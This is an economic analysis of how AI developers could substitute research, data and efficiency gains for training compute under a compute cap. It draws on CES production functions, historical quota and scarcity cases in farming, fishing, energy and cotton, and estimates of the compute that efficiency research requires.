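The square-root formula has an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. If compute becomes 1% dearer relative to the other input, the developer lowers its ratio of compute to the other input by 1%. To see what happens at other values, economists use the constant-elasticity production function, which the Minneapolis Fed's *The CES Production Functions* calls dominant in applied research. With equal weights on the two inputs it is

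capability = (½Tʳ + ½Zʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

If the inputs are perfect substitutes, only their sum matters. If neither can replace the other, the scarcer one alone determines the result, as with left and right shoes. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the square root.

Keep both prices at 1 and the target at 100. Without a cap, the cheapest mix is 100 of each input whatever σ is, so the cost is always 200. Now cap compute at 60:

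- With σ = 2, r is ½. The developer needs ½√60 + ½√Z = √100, so √Z is about 12.25 and Z about 150.
- With σ = 1, Z is 10,000 ÷ 60, or about 167.
- With σ = 0.5, r is −1. The developer needs ½ × 1/60 + ½ × 1/Z = 1/100, so 1/Z is 1/300 and Z is 300.

| | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other input at a cap of 60 | 150 | 167 | 300 |
| Cost at a cap of 60 | 210 | 227 | 360 |
| Shadow price at a cap of 60 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 25 |
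| Cost at a cap of 90 | 200.5 | 201.1 | 202.5 |
| Cost at a cap of 50 | 217 | 250 | cannot reach the target |
| Cost at a cap of 10 | 294 | 1,010 | cannot reach the target |

The shadow price of compute is (Z/T)^(1/σ), the rate at which the developer could swap the other input for compute without changing the model's capability. With σ = 0.5, it is (300/60)² = 25, so a tax would have to make compute 25 times as expensive to cause the same cut as the cap.

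A cap of 90 adds almost nothing to total cost at any of the three elasticities, so a regulator could not estimate σ from developers' costs under a light cap. The costs differ noticeably only under tighter caps. With σ = 0.5, total cost is 360 at a cap of 60 and about 2,600 at 51, and at 50 no amount of spending can keep output the same.

This floor exists whenever σ is below 1. In that case r is negative, so Zʳ shrinks towards zero as Z grows, and an unlimited supply of the other input can do no more than remove its term from the formula. What remains is ½Tʳ = (target)ʳ, which gives

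least compute = target × (½)^(σ/(1 − σ))

If compute has a weight of a instead of ½, a replaces ½. For a target of 100 and equal weights, the floor is about 79 when σ is 0.25, 50 when σ is 0.5, 12.5 when σ is 0.75, and 0.2 when σ is 0.9. When σ is 1, there is no floor, but the developer still needs some compute. When σ is 2, the developer could reach the target without any compute by buying 400 units of the other input.

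A target can be out of practical reach long before the cap falls to the floor, where the target becomes impossible. With σ = 0.9, a cap of 10 is well above the floor of 0.2, but the developer would pay about 2,230, eleven times the uncapped cost.

### Responses grow when more inputs can adjust

A developer can rent more data-labelling services within weeks, but it may need years to build a research team. Samuelson turned Le Chatelier's principle, a vague idea from physics, into a theorem about how such delays affect a buyer's response to prices. When the price of one input rises, a buyer cuts its use of that input at least as much when it can adjust other inputs as when it can't.

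Samuelson's example is a firm that employs labour and rents land. If the wage rises while the amount of land stays the same, the firm employs fewer people. If it can also change how much land it rents, it employs fewer still. This holds whether land and labour replace or complement each other, though Samuelson left the audience to work out why. If land can replace some labour, the firm rents more land and needs even fewer workers. If the two complement each other, the firm gives up some land, which makes the remaining workers less productive, so it employs even fewer.

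A three-input version of the developer's problem illustrates the size of the effect. Let the inputs be compute, researchers and data, and let capability be the cube root of their product. With all prices at 1 and a capability target of 100, the cheapest mix is 100 of each input, at a total cost of 300. If the price of compute doubles and the developer can change only its compute and data, it cuts compute to about 71 to meet the same target at the lowest cost. If it can also hire researchers, it cuts compute to about 63.

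Under a cap, the law sets the quantity of compute, so the extra flexibility lowers the bill instead:

| Compute capped at 60, three inputs | Only data adjusts | Data and researchers adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 167 | 129 |
| Researchers | 100 | 129 |
| Total cost | 327 | 318 |
| Shadow price of compute | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The cap adds 27 to the cost at first and 18 later. Measuring the added cost in the first months of a cap therefore overstates its lasting cost, and estimating σ from year-to-year changes will probably make compute look harder to replace than it is.

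Samuelson's theorem concerned small price changes, and later work extended it. Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *The LeChatelier Principle*, state it for Hicksian demand and give a version that covers large price changes. Suen, Tseng and Silberberg (2000), in *The LeChatelier principle*, show that it holds for large changes in a firm's demand for an input as long as that input and the fixed one do not switch between substitutes and complements along the way. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, drop the assumption that some inputs are completely fixed. Under standard conditions on how choices reinforce each other, they need only assume that a smaller adjustment never costs more than a larger one. Whether adjustment costs rise smoothly or include a large fixed sum affects the speed of the response but not its direction.

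Rationing also makes a buyer less responsive to prices, as Samuelson (1960) notes in *An Extension of the Lechatelier Principle*. In the two-input example with σ = 1, suppose the price of the other input doubles. An uncapped developer shifts towards compute, using 141 units of compute and 71 of the other input, and pays 283. A developer capped at 60 units of compute needs 167 units of the other input whatever the price, so it pays 393. The cap now adds 110 to the bill, compared with 27 before the price rise. The other input's price could easily rise, because a cap that binds every developer would send them all to the same researchers and data suppliers. The costs in the earlier table assume that this price stays at 1, so they may be too low for a cap on the whole industry.

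Economists have also applied rationing theory to producers. *The Theory and Measurement of Producer Response under Quotas* uses it to infer how tobacco farmers under a quota system would behave without quotas. It estimates a supply elasticity of about 7, so a 1% higher price would increase tobacco output by about 7%. Economists could in principle use the same method on AI developers under a compute cap, but they would need detailed records of inputs and costs, few of which laboratories publish.

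### Algorithmic efficiency as the other input

If capability depends only on effective compute, then training compute and algorithmic efficiency trade off exactly as in the square-root formula, with σ = 1, and there is no compute floor.

But nobody sells efficiency by the unit at a constant price. Developers produce it through research, and improvements usually become harder to find as the easy ones run out. A simple way to represent this is to let the total research cost of reaching an efficiency level A be

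research cost = k × Aᵐ

where k sets the overall cost of research and m shows how quickly it becomes more expensive. If a cap halves the allowed compute, the developer must double A, which multiplies the research cost by 2ᵐ. The table gives the factor for deeper cuts as well:

| Compute allowed, as a share of what the target needs at present efficiency | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
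| One half | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| One tenth | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| One hundredth | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

These figures cover all the research needed to reach an efficiency level, including what developers have already paid for. With m = 1, a developer who must make up for a tenfold cut has to spend nine times as much on new research as it took to reach today's efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the "return to research" gives a rough guide to m. This return is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If each year's improvement is proportional to that year's research effort, and improvements get steadily harder as efficiency rises, then total research cost follows k × Aᵐ, where m is the inverse of the return. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, so the return and m are both 1.

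That number is uncertain. The efficiency estimate dates from 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year because they do not know how laboratories divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI models that do research. If research effort instead grew fivefold each year while efficiency tripled, m would be about 1.5, and halving the allowed compute would multiply the research cost by 2.8.

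The elasticity between compute and research spending is still 1 for every value of m, because the two inputs still multiply. If a developer spends R on research, its efficiency is proportional to R^(1/m), so capability depends on T × R^(1/m). A higher m only reduces how much each extra dollar of research contributes. With m = 1, prices of 1 and suitable units, the problem is identical to the worked example, so a tenfold cut in compute raises the cost from 200 to 1,010.

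#### One improvement can serve many models

A developer can reuse a better training method in later runs, but each run uses up its compute. The worked example assigns the full cost of research to one model, so it overstates what a cap would cost a developer that expects to train many models.

Take m = 1 again and suppose the developer wants to train several models, all to the same target. It pays for research once and for compute each time. A developer without a cap will also do more research when it plans more models, since each improvement saves compute in every run. The cheapest totals are:

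| Models trained to the target | Without a cap | Compute capped at 10 per run | Capped cost ÷ uncapped cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,010 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 632 | 1,100 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 |

With 100 models to train, the developer would choose 10 units of compute per run even without the cap, so the cap changes nothing. A developer that can reuse an improvement more often does more research even without a cap, so a cap on each run raises its costs less.

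Labs' spending looks more like the lower rows of the table. Cunningham and colleagues show that a firm that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity, the percentage gain in output from 1% more of it. With m = 1 and a single model to train, a developer should therefore split its money equally between research and the final run. But in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments and other unreleased training as for final runs. A company with m = 1 would do that if it expected its research to serve final runs costing about nine times as much as that year's. A much lower m would also explain it. The comparison is crude because it leaves out salaries and because some of the compute for experiments and unreleased training probably went on things other than efficiency.

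#### Copying lowers the bill for the copier

Other developers can use a method too. In the example, a developer that copies all the efficiency it needs pays 10 for compute under the tight cap, compared with the 200 it would have paid for compute and research with no cap and no rival to copy from. As a group, ten developers who share their methods are in the same position as one developer who trains ten models.

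Copying also weakens the incentive to do research, because a company gains less from paying for a method that it expects rivals to have within months. Each company may prefer to wait for another to develop the method, which economists call free-riding. If a cap binds all companies, at least one of them still has to pay for the extra research unless governments or universities do. The fast spread of ideas therefore helps individual developers more than it helps the industry reach a new level of efficiency.

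The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues tries to make both routes expensive. Its restrictions on research raise k in the formula, and its approved list of training methods stops a developer from using what it has copied. If σ is 1, the target remains reachable under any cap above zero, so a government that wants to keep raising the cost of reaching it must keep lowering the cap or raise the cost of research.

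#### When the cap also covers research

A limit on chip holdings changes the calculation because it also restricts experiments. Researchers can sometimes replace experiments with more careful thought or smaller tests, so σ between researchers and experimental compute matters too. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate this σ by treating the choice as a Hicksian problem, in which a laboratory minimises the cost of a given amount of research effort. They get 2.58 or about zero, depending on how they model experiments.

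Whitfill and Wu also allow for a penalty when many people do research at the same time, so that doubling the effort may less than double the rate of discovery. With such a penalty, a developer that wants ten times the efficiency within a year would pay more than k × Aᵐ. Waiting would lower the cost. Others may also pay part of it, since efficiency would probably keep growing to some extent across the field under a cap.

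### Which textbook results carry over

A cap can't reduce the lowest cost of reaching a target, because anything a developer can do under the cap it could also do before. This holds for any σ and m, but it assumes that the developer knew its options. Cunningham and colleagues note that when firms don't choose the cheapest mix, their spending reflects what they believe each input contributes, which may be wrong. Scarcity could therefore lead developers to find savings, as Barnett expects, although a company that spends billions on compute already has a strong reason to look for them.

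The Le Chatelier principle also applies here, because Dekel and colleagues assume so little about the cost of adjusting. It may even understate the response, since the textbook buyer only moves between known methods, while a developer under a lasting cap can also choose which methods to look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a long-term limit on compute might steer research towards methods that suit small training runs, as already happens to some extent in academic laboratories with few chips. The textbook buyer also eventually finishes adjusting, but a developer that keeps doing research does not, so the cost of reaching a given target under a fixed cap keeps falling.

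The shadow price is less secure, because Deaton and Muellbauer assume convex preferences, which for a developer means it can move smoothly from one mix of inputs to another. Some improvements can't be bought in parts. Suppose the only available improvement is a new model design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, the estimated gain from the transformer. A developer that needs 100 units of compute and may use 60 must pay for the entire discovery, after which it needs only 14. Any cap from 14 to 60 then costs it the same, so within that range it would pay nothing for permission to use more compute, but below 14 the cap suddenly binds again.

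The compute floor needs the most revision, because the textbook holds technology fixed. Suppose capability depends on effective compute and data, with σ = 0.5 between them, equal weights and a target of 100. The developer then needs at least 50 units of effective compute, however much data it buys. The floor on actual compute is 50 divided by efficiency. At an efficiency of 1, a cap of 10 makes the target impossible. At an efficiency of 5, the floor falls to 10. At an efficiency of 10, the developer can reach the target with 10 units of compute and the original 100 units of data, plus whatever the research cost. A cap in FLOP therefore blocks the target only until efficiency rises enough, unless the improvements don't work in training runs as small as the cap allows.

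## What happened when one input was capped or scarce in farming, fishing and industry

Farmers, fishing fleets and manufacturers have faced caps and shortages for much longer than AI developers have, and economists have measured how easily these producers replaced the limited input with others.

### Farmland

In the 1950s American farmers grew more than they could sell at government-supported prices, so the government limited how much land they could plant with wheat, cotton, rice, peanuts and tobacco. Farmers who exceeded their allotment paid a penalty when they sold the crop. Farmers could still use as much fertiliser, machinery and labour as they liked, and plant other crops on the land they had freed.

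According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Economic Effects of Acreage Control Programs in the 1950's* (1962), farmers cut the harvested area of these five crops by a third between 1952 and 1955, but output fell by only 12%. The yield per acre therefore rose by about 30% in three years, mostly because farmers kept their best land in these crops and took out the worst. The five crops and the other major crops then developed differently:

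| | Five crops under quota | Other major crops |
|---|---|---|
| Harvested area, 1952–55 | down 33 million acres | up 25 million acres |
| Fertiliser per acre, 1950–54 | up 20% | up 70% |
| Yield per acre, 1955–60 | up less than 10% | up 30% |
| Total output, 1953–60 | about the same | up 40% |

From 1952 to 1960, yields rose about as much on uncapped crops as on capped ones, which suggests that the limits did not push farmers to use more fertiliser and better seed. After an initial jump, yields grew more slowly on the capped crops, partly because growers of cotton, tobacco, peanuts and rice already used a lot of fertiliser. Farming methods were improving anyway, which gradually made the limits less effective.

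Limits on wheat acreage held output down for about four years. The national allotment stayed at about 55 million acres from 1955. Growers harvested about 30% less land that year than in 1952, and production fell almost as much. But by 1958–60 they were producing nearly 15% more wheat than in 1951–53 on about 20% less land, with some help from good weather.

Fertiliser was a cheap replacement for land. A ton of plant nutrients cost about $175 and added as much output as 25 acres, or $7 for each acre replaced. The Economic Research Service calculates that the extra fertiliser used between 1955 and 1960 added as much output as 35 million acres. That was more than the 28 million acres the government was paying farmers to take out of production in 1960 under a separate scheme. But the calculation assumes that fertiliser caused 40% of the rise in yields, which was the agency's cautious guess.

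Some acreage limits did reduce output for the whole decade. Farmers produced less tobacco, rice and peanuts in 1959 and 1960 than in the early 1950s. Tobacco growers harvested about a third less land, and tobacco was the only controlled crop whose price rose. The Economic Research Service concludes that acreage limits can control production if the government is free to keep lowering them. For cotton, rice and peanuts, the law barred the government from lowering them below a set minimum. Corn had allotments but no penalties for selling more. Complying farmers never planted more than 40% of the acreage in the main corn area, and total acreage there hardly changed in the first two years.

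In later decades the government mostly relied on voluntary programmes that rewarded farmers for leaving land idle. When output falls by less than the planted area, economists call it slippage. Love and Foster, in *Commodity Program Slippage Rates for Corn and Wheat* (1990), estimated it for 1964 to 1986 with eight equations that jointly explain yields, fertiliser use and how much land farmers idled. When farmers idled 1% of their corn land, the yield on the rest rose by 0.48 to 0.58%, which cancelled about half of the effect on output. For wheat, the yield rose by 0.29 to 0.37%. Love and Foster assumed that slippage weakens as farmers idle more land, but other assumptions fitted their data equally well.

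Some researchers attribute slippage to farmers idling their worst land and spreading their own labour and attention over fewer acres, but they could not separate the two effects. *Field-Level Measurements of Land Productivity and Program Slippage*, using data on individual North Carolina corn fields, attributes only a minor part of the rise in yields to idling poor land, so most of the increase there must have come from other changes.

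Farmers outside the programmes weakened them further by planting more because they expected higher prices. Ericksen and Collins, in *Effectiveness of Acreage Reduction Programs* (1985), found that for every 10 acres of corn land idled between 1982 and 1984, the harvested area fell by only 7.6 acres. They also estimated that corn yields rise by 3% for every 10% of the land that farmers idle. By these figures, idling 10% of the corn land cut output by about 5%. A big enough programme still had a large effect. In 1983, when farmers idled 78 million acres, they harvested 29% less corn land than the year before.

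### Fishing

When a government protects fish by limiting the number of boats or their days at sea, boat owners can still buy better equipment. *Technological Development and Fisheries Management* (Eigaard, Marchal and colleagues, 2014) reviews the effects of new electronics, gear, engines and ways of handling the catch. It estimates that catchability, the share of a fish stock that a given amount of fishing removes, rises by 3.2% a year on average. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly examined more than 50 studies and found a lower rate of about 2% a year, enough to double a fleet's fishing power in 35 years, according to the trade news site SeafoodSource.

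The arithmetic is the same as for effective compute:

effective fishing effort = days at sea × catchability

If the amount each boat can catch grows by 3.2% a year, a regulator would have to cut the permitted days by 27% over ten years to keep fishing pressure constant. In a University of British Columbia news release, the researchers complain that studies of fisheries tend to count boats and crew and ignore this growth.

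These averages are good evidence that a fixed cap loosens over time, but they can't show whether capping an input speeds up innovation, because they include improvements that boat owners would have made without any limit. More fishing power also doesn't always mean a larger catch, which depends on how many fish are left. Pauly says the world's marine catch has fallen by 1.2 million tonnes a year since 1996, although new technology lets boats fish deeper and farther out.

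### Energy after the 1970s price shocks

When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, American firms at first used almost as much energy as before and paid more for it. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019) infer this in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* from the share of national output spent on fossil fuels, which closely followed the fuel price.

They use the constant-elasticity formula from the previous section to measure substitution between fossil energy and a combination of capital and labour. Each input has its own efficiency level, which can grow over time. Two statistical methods gave elasticities of 0.054 and 0.005, both close to zero. With an elasticity of 0.054 and energy at 5% of costs, the formula for the floor implies that firms needed at least 84% of their original energy to keep output the same, however much capital and labour they added.

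Hassler and colleagues used the elasticity to calculate from prices and quantities how efficiently firms used energy. Energy efficiency grew by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009, multiplying by about 2.5 over the second period. Growth also sped up after 1973 in manufacturing alone, though a little less sharply, so the change was not simply due to the economy moving from factories to services, which may need less energy.

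While energy efficiency grew faster, the efficiency of capital and labour grew more slowly. Hassler and colleagues assume that the total amount of research is fixed, so effort spent on saving energy leaves less for other projects. They estimate that giving up 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth in capital and labour efficiency raises growth in energy efficiency by about 1.4 points.

In the model's long run, fossil energy use falls by 1.5% a year while output grows by 1.9%. Energy takes about 7% of national income, or around 14% if the trade-off is estimated from slower-moving trends in the data. Without energy-saving innovation, its share would approach 100%. In a simplified version of the model, the elasticity of substitution rises to exactly 1 once firms can choose which kind of efficiency to improve, matching the elasticity between compute and efficiency research in the previous section.

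The long-run numbers are projections from one country's experience of one large shock. Hassler and colleagues also note that studies of particular technologies find somewhat less room for substitution. The gap between short-run and long-run substitution is better supported. Casey (2017) also includes this gap in a model of American energy use, where firms can choose how much energy new equipment will need but can't easily change it afterwards.

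### Cotton during the American Civil War

In 1860 Britain bought 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. The Union navy's blockade of Southern ports then cut off most of the American supply. Indian cotton was the only large alternative, but it was lower in quality and hard to clean. Output of cotton textiles fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut.

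Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used patent records to see how inventors responded. Patents for gins, openers and carding machines, which separate the fibres from the seeds and clean them, rose sharply relative to patents for other cotton-spinning machinery. Simple improvements came in the first year of the war and more advanced machines later, with a peak in the third year. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon calculates that mills wasted 19 to 30% less Indian cotton in 1868 than in 1862.

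Prices provide a second test. Indian cotton became cheaper relative to American cotton at the start of the war, as expected, since it was now relatively more plentiful. Its relative price recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but Britain bought too little of them to attract many inventors. Their relative prices stayed low, so the new machines are a likely reason for the recovery in Indian cotton's price.

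British inventors mostly made plentiful Indian cotton more useful, whereas American firms in the 1970s learned to save expensive energy. The economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of innovation, which Hanlon tests, can account for both. When an input becomes more plentiful, the machines that use it have a bigger market, but the goods they make sell for less. If the two inputs replace each other easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), the bigger market matters more and inventors work on the plentiful input. If the elasticity is below 1, they work on the scarce one. Estimates for Indian and American cotton range from about 2 to over 5, though Hanlon considers them imprecise, and the elasticity for energy was close to zero.

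The theory implies that if compute is hard to replace, a cap would direct research towards saving compute. If it is easy to replace, researchers would work more on getting value out of data and other inputs that stay plentiful.

### Existing methods and new ones

In both the energy and cotton cases, producers could do little to substitute for the scarce input with the equipment they had, and much more once they had changed it. This goes further than the Le Chatelier principle, which takes the available methods as given, because many of the new methods did not exist when the shortage began.

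Farming fits the pattern less well. Farmers responded quickly by keeping their best land in production, and the later gains came from progress that also benefited uncapped crops. So a cap can lose its effect even without encouraging innovation. The fishing averages suggest the same.

The speed of substitution varied widely. Machine makers adapted to Indian cotton within about three years and wheat growers exceeded their old output after about four, but American firms needed 36 years to raise energy efficiency 2.5-fold. In each case, substitution was slow enough that the shortage or cap had a real effect first.

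### What differs for AI

Efficiency grows much faster in AI than in fishing. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, AI developers gain as much efficiency in one year as fishing boats gain in 35 years at 3.2% a year. A fixed FLOP cap could therefore loosen as much in a few years as a limit on fishing days does in a century.

On the other hand, land made up no more than 10% of the yearly value of inputs in American farming, while compute made up half of the cost in the previous section's worked example. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, a producer that loses a third of an input making up 10% of its costs needs about 5% more of everything else to keep output the same. If the input made up half of its costs, the producer needs 50% more. So farmers probably worked around their limits more easily than an AI developer could with the methods it already has.

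Under a limit on chips, AI researchers need chips both to train models and to look for ways of using fewer. By contrast, an inventor could improve a gin for Indian cotton without any American cotton, and chemical companies needed little farmland to develop better fertiliser.

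## Whether efficiency research can go on without much compute

A developer that responds to a compute cap by using more efficient methods must first find them, which usually takes experiments. A cap on the size of training runs still allows smaller experiments, but a limit on chips restricts those too. How much a chip limit slows efficiency research depends on how much compute the research needs and whether more researchers, human or AI, can make up for fewer experiments.

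### The compute behind past improvements

Barnett's catalogue of 36 improvements to pretraining has the most direct data on whether efficiency research can go on without much compute. Developers used each of them in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models on which those two build. Barnett chose these models because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers described the training in detail.

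For each improvement, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it and estimated how many operations it took to train every model in the paper, and the combined speed of the chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. That total includes the versions they trained with a component removed to test whether it mattered. A single H100 at full speed could perform that many operations in about eleven hours.

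Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these spread a training run across many chips or do the same calculation faster. Since the mathematical result doesn't change, researchers can check them without training a whole model, but they may need a lot of chips at once. ZeRO, which divides training memory among many chips, took almost no operations to develop but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

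A cap at the level of GPT-2's training run, a little over 10²¹ FLOP, would have allowed about half of the improvements on the list, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett notes that doubling either cap would change little, because the improvements that took a significant amount of compute are spread from 2 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The proportion was much higher for older improvements than for recent ones. The table counts how many entries in Barnett's list would have fitted under different limits:

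| Limit on total operations | All 36 | The 22 from 2014–2022 | The 14 from 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 21 | 8 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 | 22 | 14 |

Barnett estimates that the compute used to develop each improvement grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding improvements that took negligible compute. The speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. If these trends continue until 2028, the median improvement will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below the compute that developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

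Researchers can make up for some missing hardware by running experiments for longer. Eight H100s at 30% of their top speed perform about 7.6 × 10²² FLOP in a year, roughly what the median efficiency improvement of 2023 and 2024 took. An improvement requiring the compute projected for 2028 would take them 13 years.

But researchers tend to use the chips they have, and Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop an improvement rises with the hardware available. Some of the growth in that number may therefore come from larger budgets rather than a greater need for compute.

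Other gaps in the data make research appear to have used less compute than it did. Barnett counts only the experiments in the published paper, leaving out failed attempts, earlier work the paper built on, and most later tests of whether a method works at scale. The totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though not on the compute they needed. The list also omits post-training and unpublished work by closed laboratories such as OpenAI. The finding about hardware is the weaker of the two, because 13 of the 36 entries have no hardware figure, including all eight from 2024.

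### What laboratories spend on experiments

The operations in Barnett's list total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour to rent and that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of its top speed. Under these assumptions, the published experiments behind all 36 improvements would cost between $2 million and $8 million. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research and development compute outside its final training runs, at least 500 times as much.

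OpenAI also spent that money on synthetic data, basic research and models it never released, so only part of it went to efficiency research. Barnett's figures are probably far below what a leading laboratory spends on finding better methods. OpenAI's total is higher than that work requires, because a company with plenty of chips can test ideas that one with fewer would skip.

The OpenAI figure is an estimate. Journalists reported that documents OpenAI showed to investors listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion as one year's share of research compute costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research cost for 2024 at $2 billion. It added this to the training figure because OpenAI has not said how it separates training from research.

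Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared them with OpenAI:

| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

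These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

A company that follows others should be able to skip many experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but the share of MiniMax's compute that goes to final runs falls to about 12% if its video model Hailuo isn't counted among them. Epoch AI concludes that borrowing ideas from the leaders doesn't remove the need for experiments. It may greatly reduce that need, though, since MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between $100 million and $200 million on compute outside final runs, about 2 to 4% of what OpenAI spent.

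Laboratories can also move compute from final training runs to experiments even when no law requires it. OpenAI's compute spending on research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A ceiling on the compute used in each training run would encourage this shift.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

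A laboratory with fewer chips could hire more people to design better experiments and choose which ones to run. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well this works from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They assume that a laboratory wants a certain amount of research effort, F̄, and buys the cheapest combination of researchers (H) and research compute (K) that provides it. If w is the wage and r the price of compute, the laboratory minimises

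wH + rK, subject to F(K, H) = F̄

When F is a constant-elasticity function like the one in the section on input mixes, the cheapest combination satisfies

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

This equation gives the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and laboratories bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending. In this equation, that means compute and researchers replace each other easily.

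An operation in 2024 may not have bought as much research as an operation in 2016, however. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, they need experiments of that size, and each one takes more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also count compute as the number of frontier-sized experiments it can pay for, which is research compute divided by the compute of the year's training runs (T). This gives

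ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

and an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, no number of extra researchers can make up for a missing experiment.

The estimates differ because the price of a computing operation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so these experiments became more expensive even relative to wages. Labs kept paying for them, and wages took a falling share of their spending.

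The data can't settle which equation is right. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so the second equation's estimate depends only on whether the number of staff moved with prices. OpenAI's spending in 2025 suggests that the ratio does change.

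Adding training compute to the first equation changes σ, which shouldn't happen if the equation is correct. The first equation relies less on the doubtful ratio than the second does, but its estimate is less stable than it looks. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, while calculating compute prices in another way gives 0.89, which is below 1, the level above which inputs replace each other easily. The second equation gives values near or below zero in every version. Wages for many of the observations come from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

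Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper method they propose is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The second equation is less favourable to caps than a σ of zero suggests, because the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory can run depends on how large the frontier is. Suppose a laboratory has 10²⁶ FLOP for research and trains its largest model with 10²⁶ FLOP, so it has enough for one full-sized experiment. If each run were capped at 10²⁵ FLOP, it could run ten experiments of the largest permitted size. A chip limit that cut both its research compute and its largest training run tenfold would still leave enough for one. Research would slow down only if the laboratory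 kept training at 10²⁶ FLOP with fewer chips. So if researchers need experiments the size of their largest permitted run, a cap need not reduce the number they can do, and progress would depend on whether there are good methods to find at that size.

#### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee, each working 30 times as fast as a person, while compute grew only as fast as it had before. Most said the time it takes to run experiments would be the main limit, and one said researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

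The researchers still thought that 900 times as much labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. One expected 30 years of progress to take 10 years, and another expected 60 years of progress to take 3. They disagreed widely about where the gains would come from. One estimated that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, and another estimated that it would do so tenfold.

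In a constant-elasticity function with equal weights, a 2-fold gain from 900 times the labour implies a σ of about 0.5, and a 20-fold gain implies about 0.93. That is a rough conversion, since the researchers were guessing about progress as a whole, but it puts them between the two estimates from spending data. The next table uses the same function to show how many researchers a laboratory would need to keep up its research after losing nine tenths of its research compute, or of its frontier-sized experiments in the second row:

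| Basis for σ | σ | Researchers needed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, compute counted directly | 2.58 | 2.5 times as many |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier-sized experiments | about 0 | no number is enough |
| Whitfill and Wu, compute counted directly, other compute prices | 0.89 | 25 times as many |
| Forethought's interviews, fastest progress | 0.93 | 16 times as many |
| Forethought's interviews, slowest progress | 0.5 | no number is enough |

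Small differences in σ matter a great deal, because a laboratory could perhaps hire two and a half times as many researchers, but not 16 or 25 times as many. The interviewer found the five researchers through professional contacts, and Forethought thinks they mostly represent people who expect fast progress.

### AI agents as researchers

Laboratories can now also get research labour from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little help. Agents can write code, run experiments and look for faults. A company that can't hire 25 times as many people may be able to run that many copies of a model. However, each copy uses inference compute, the compute that runs a finished model, so replacing experiments with agents saves less compute than replacing them with people.

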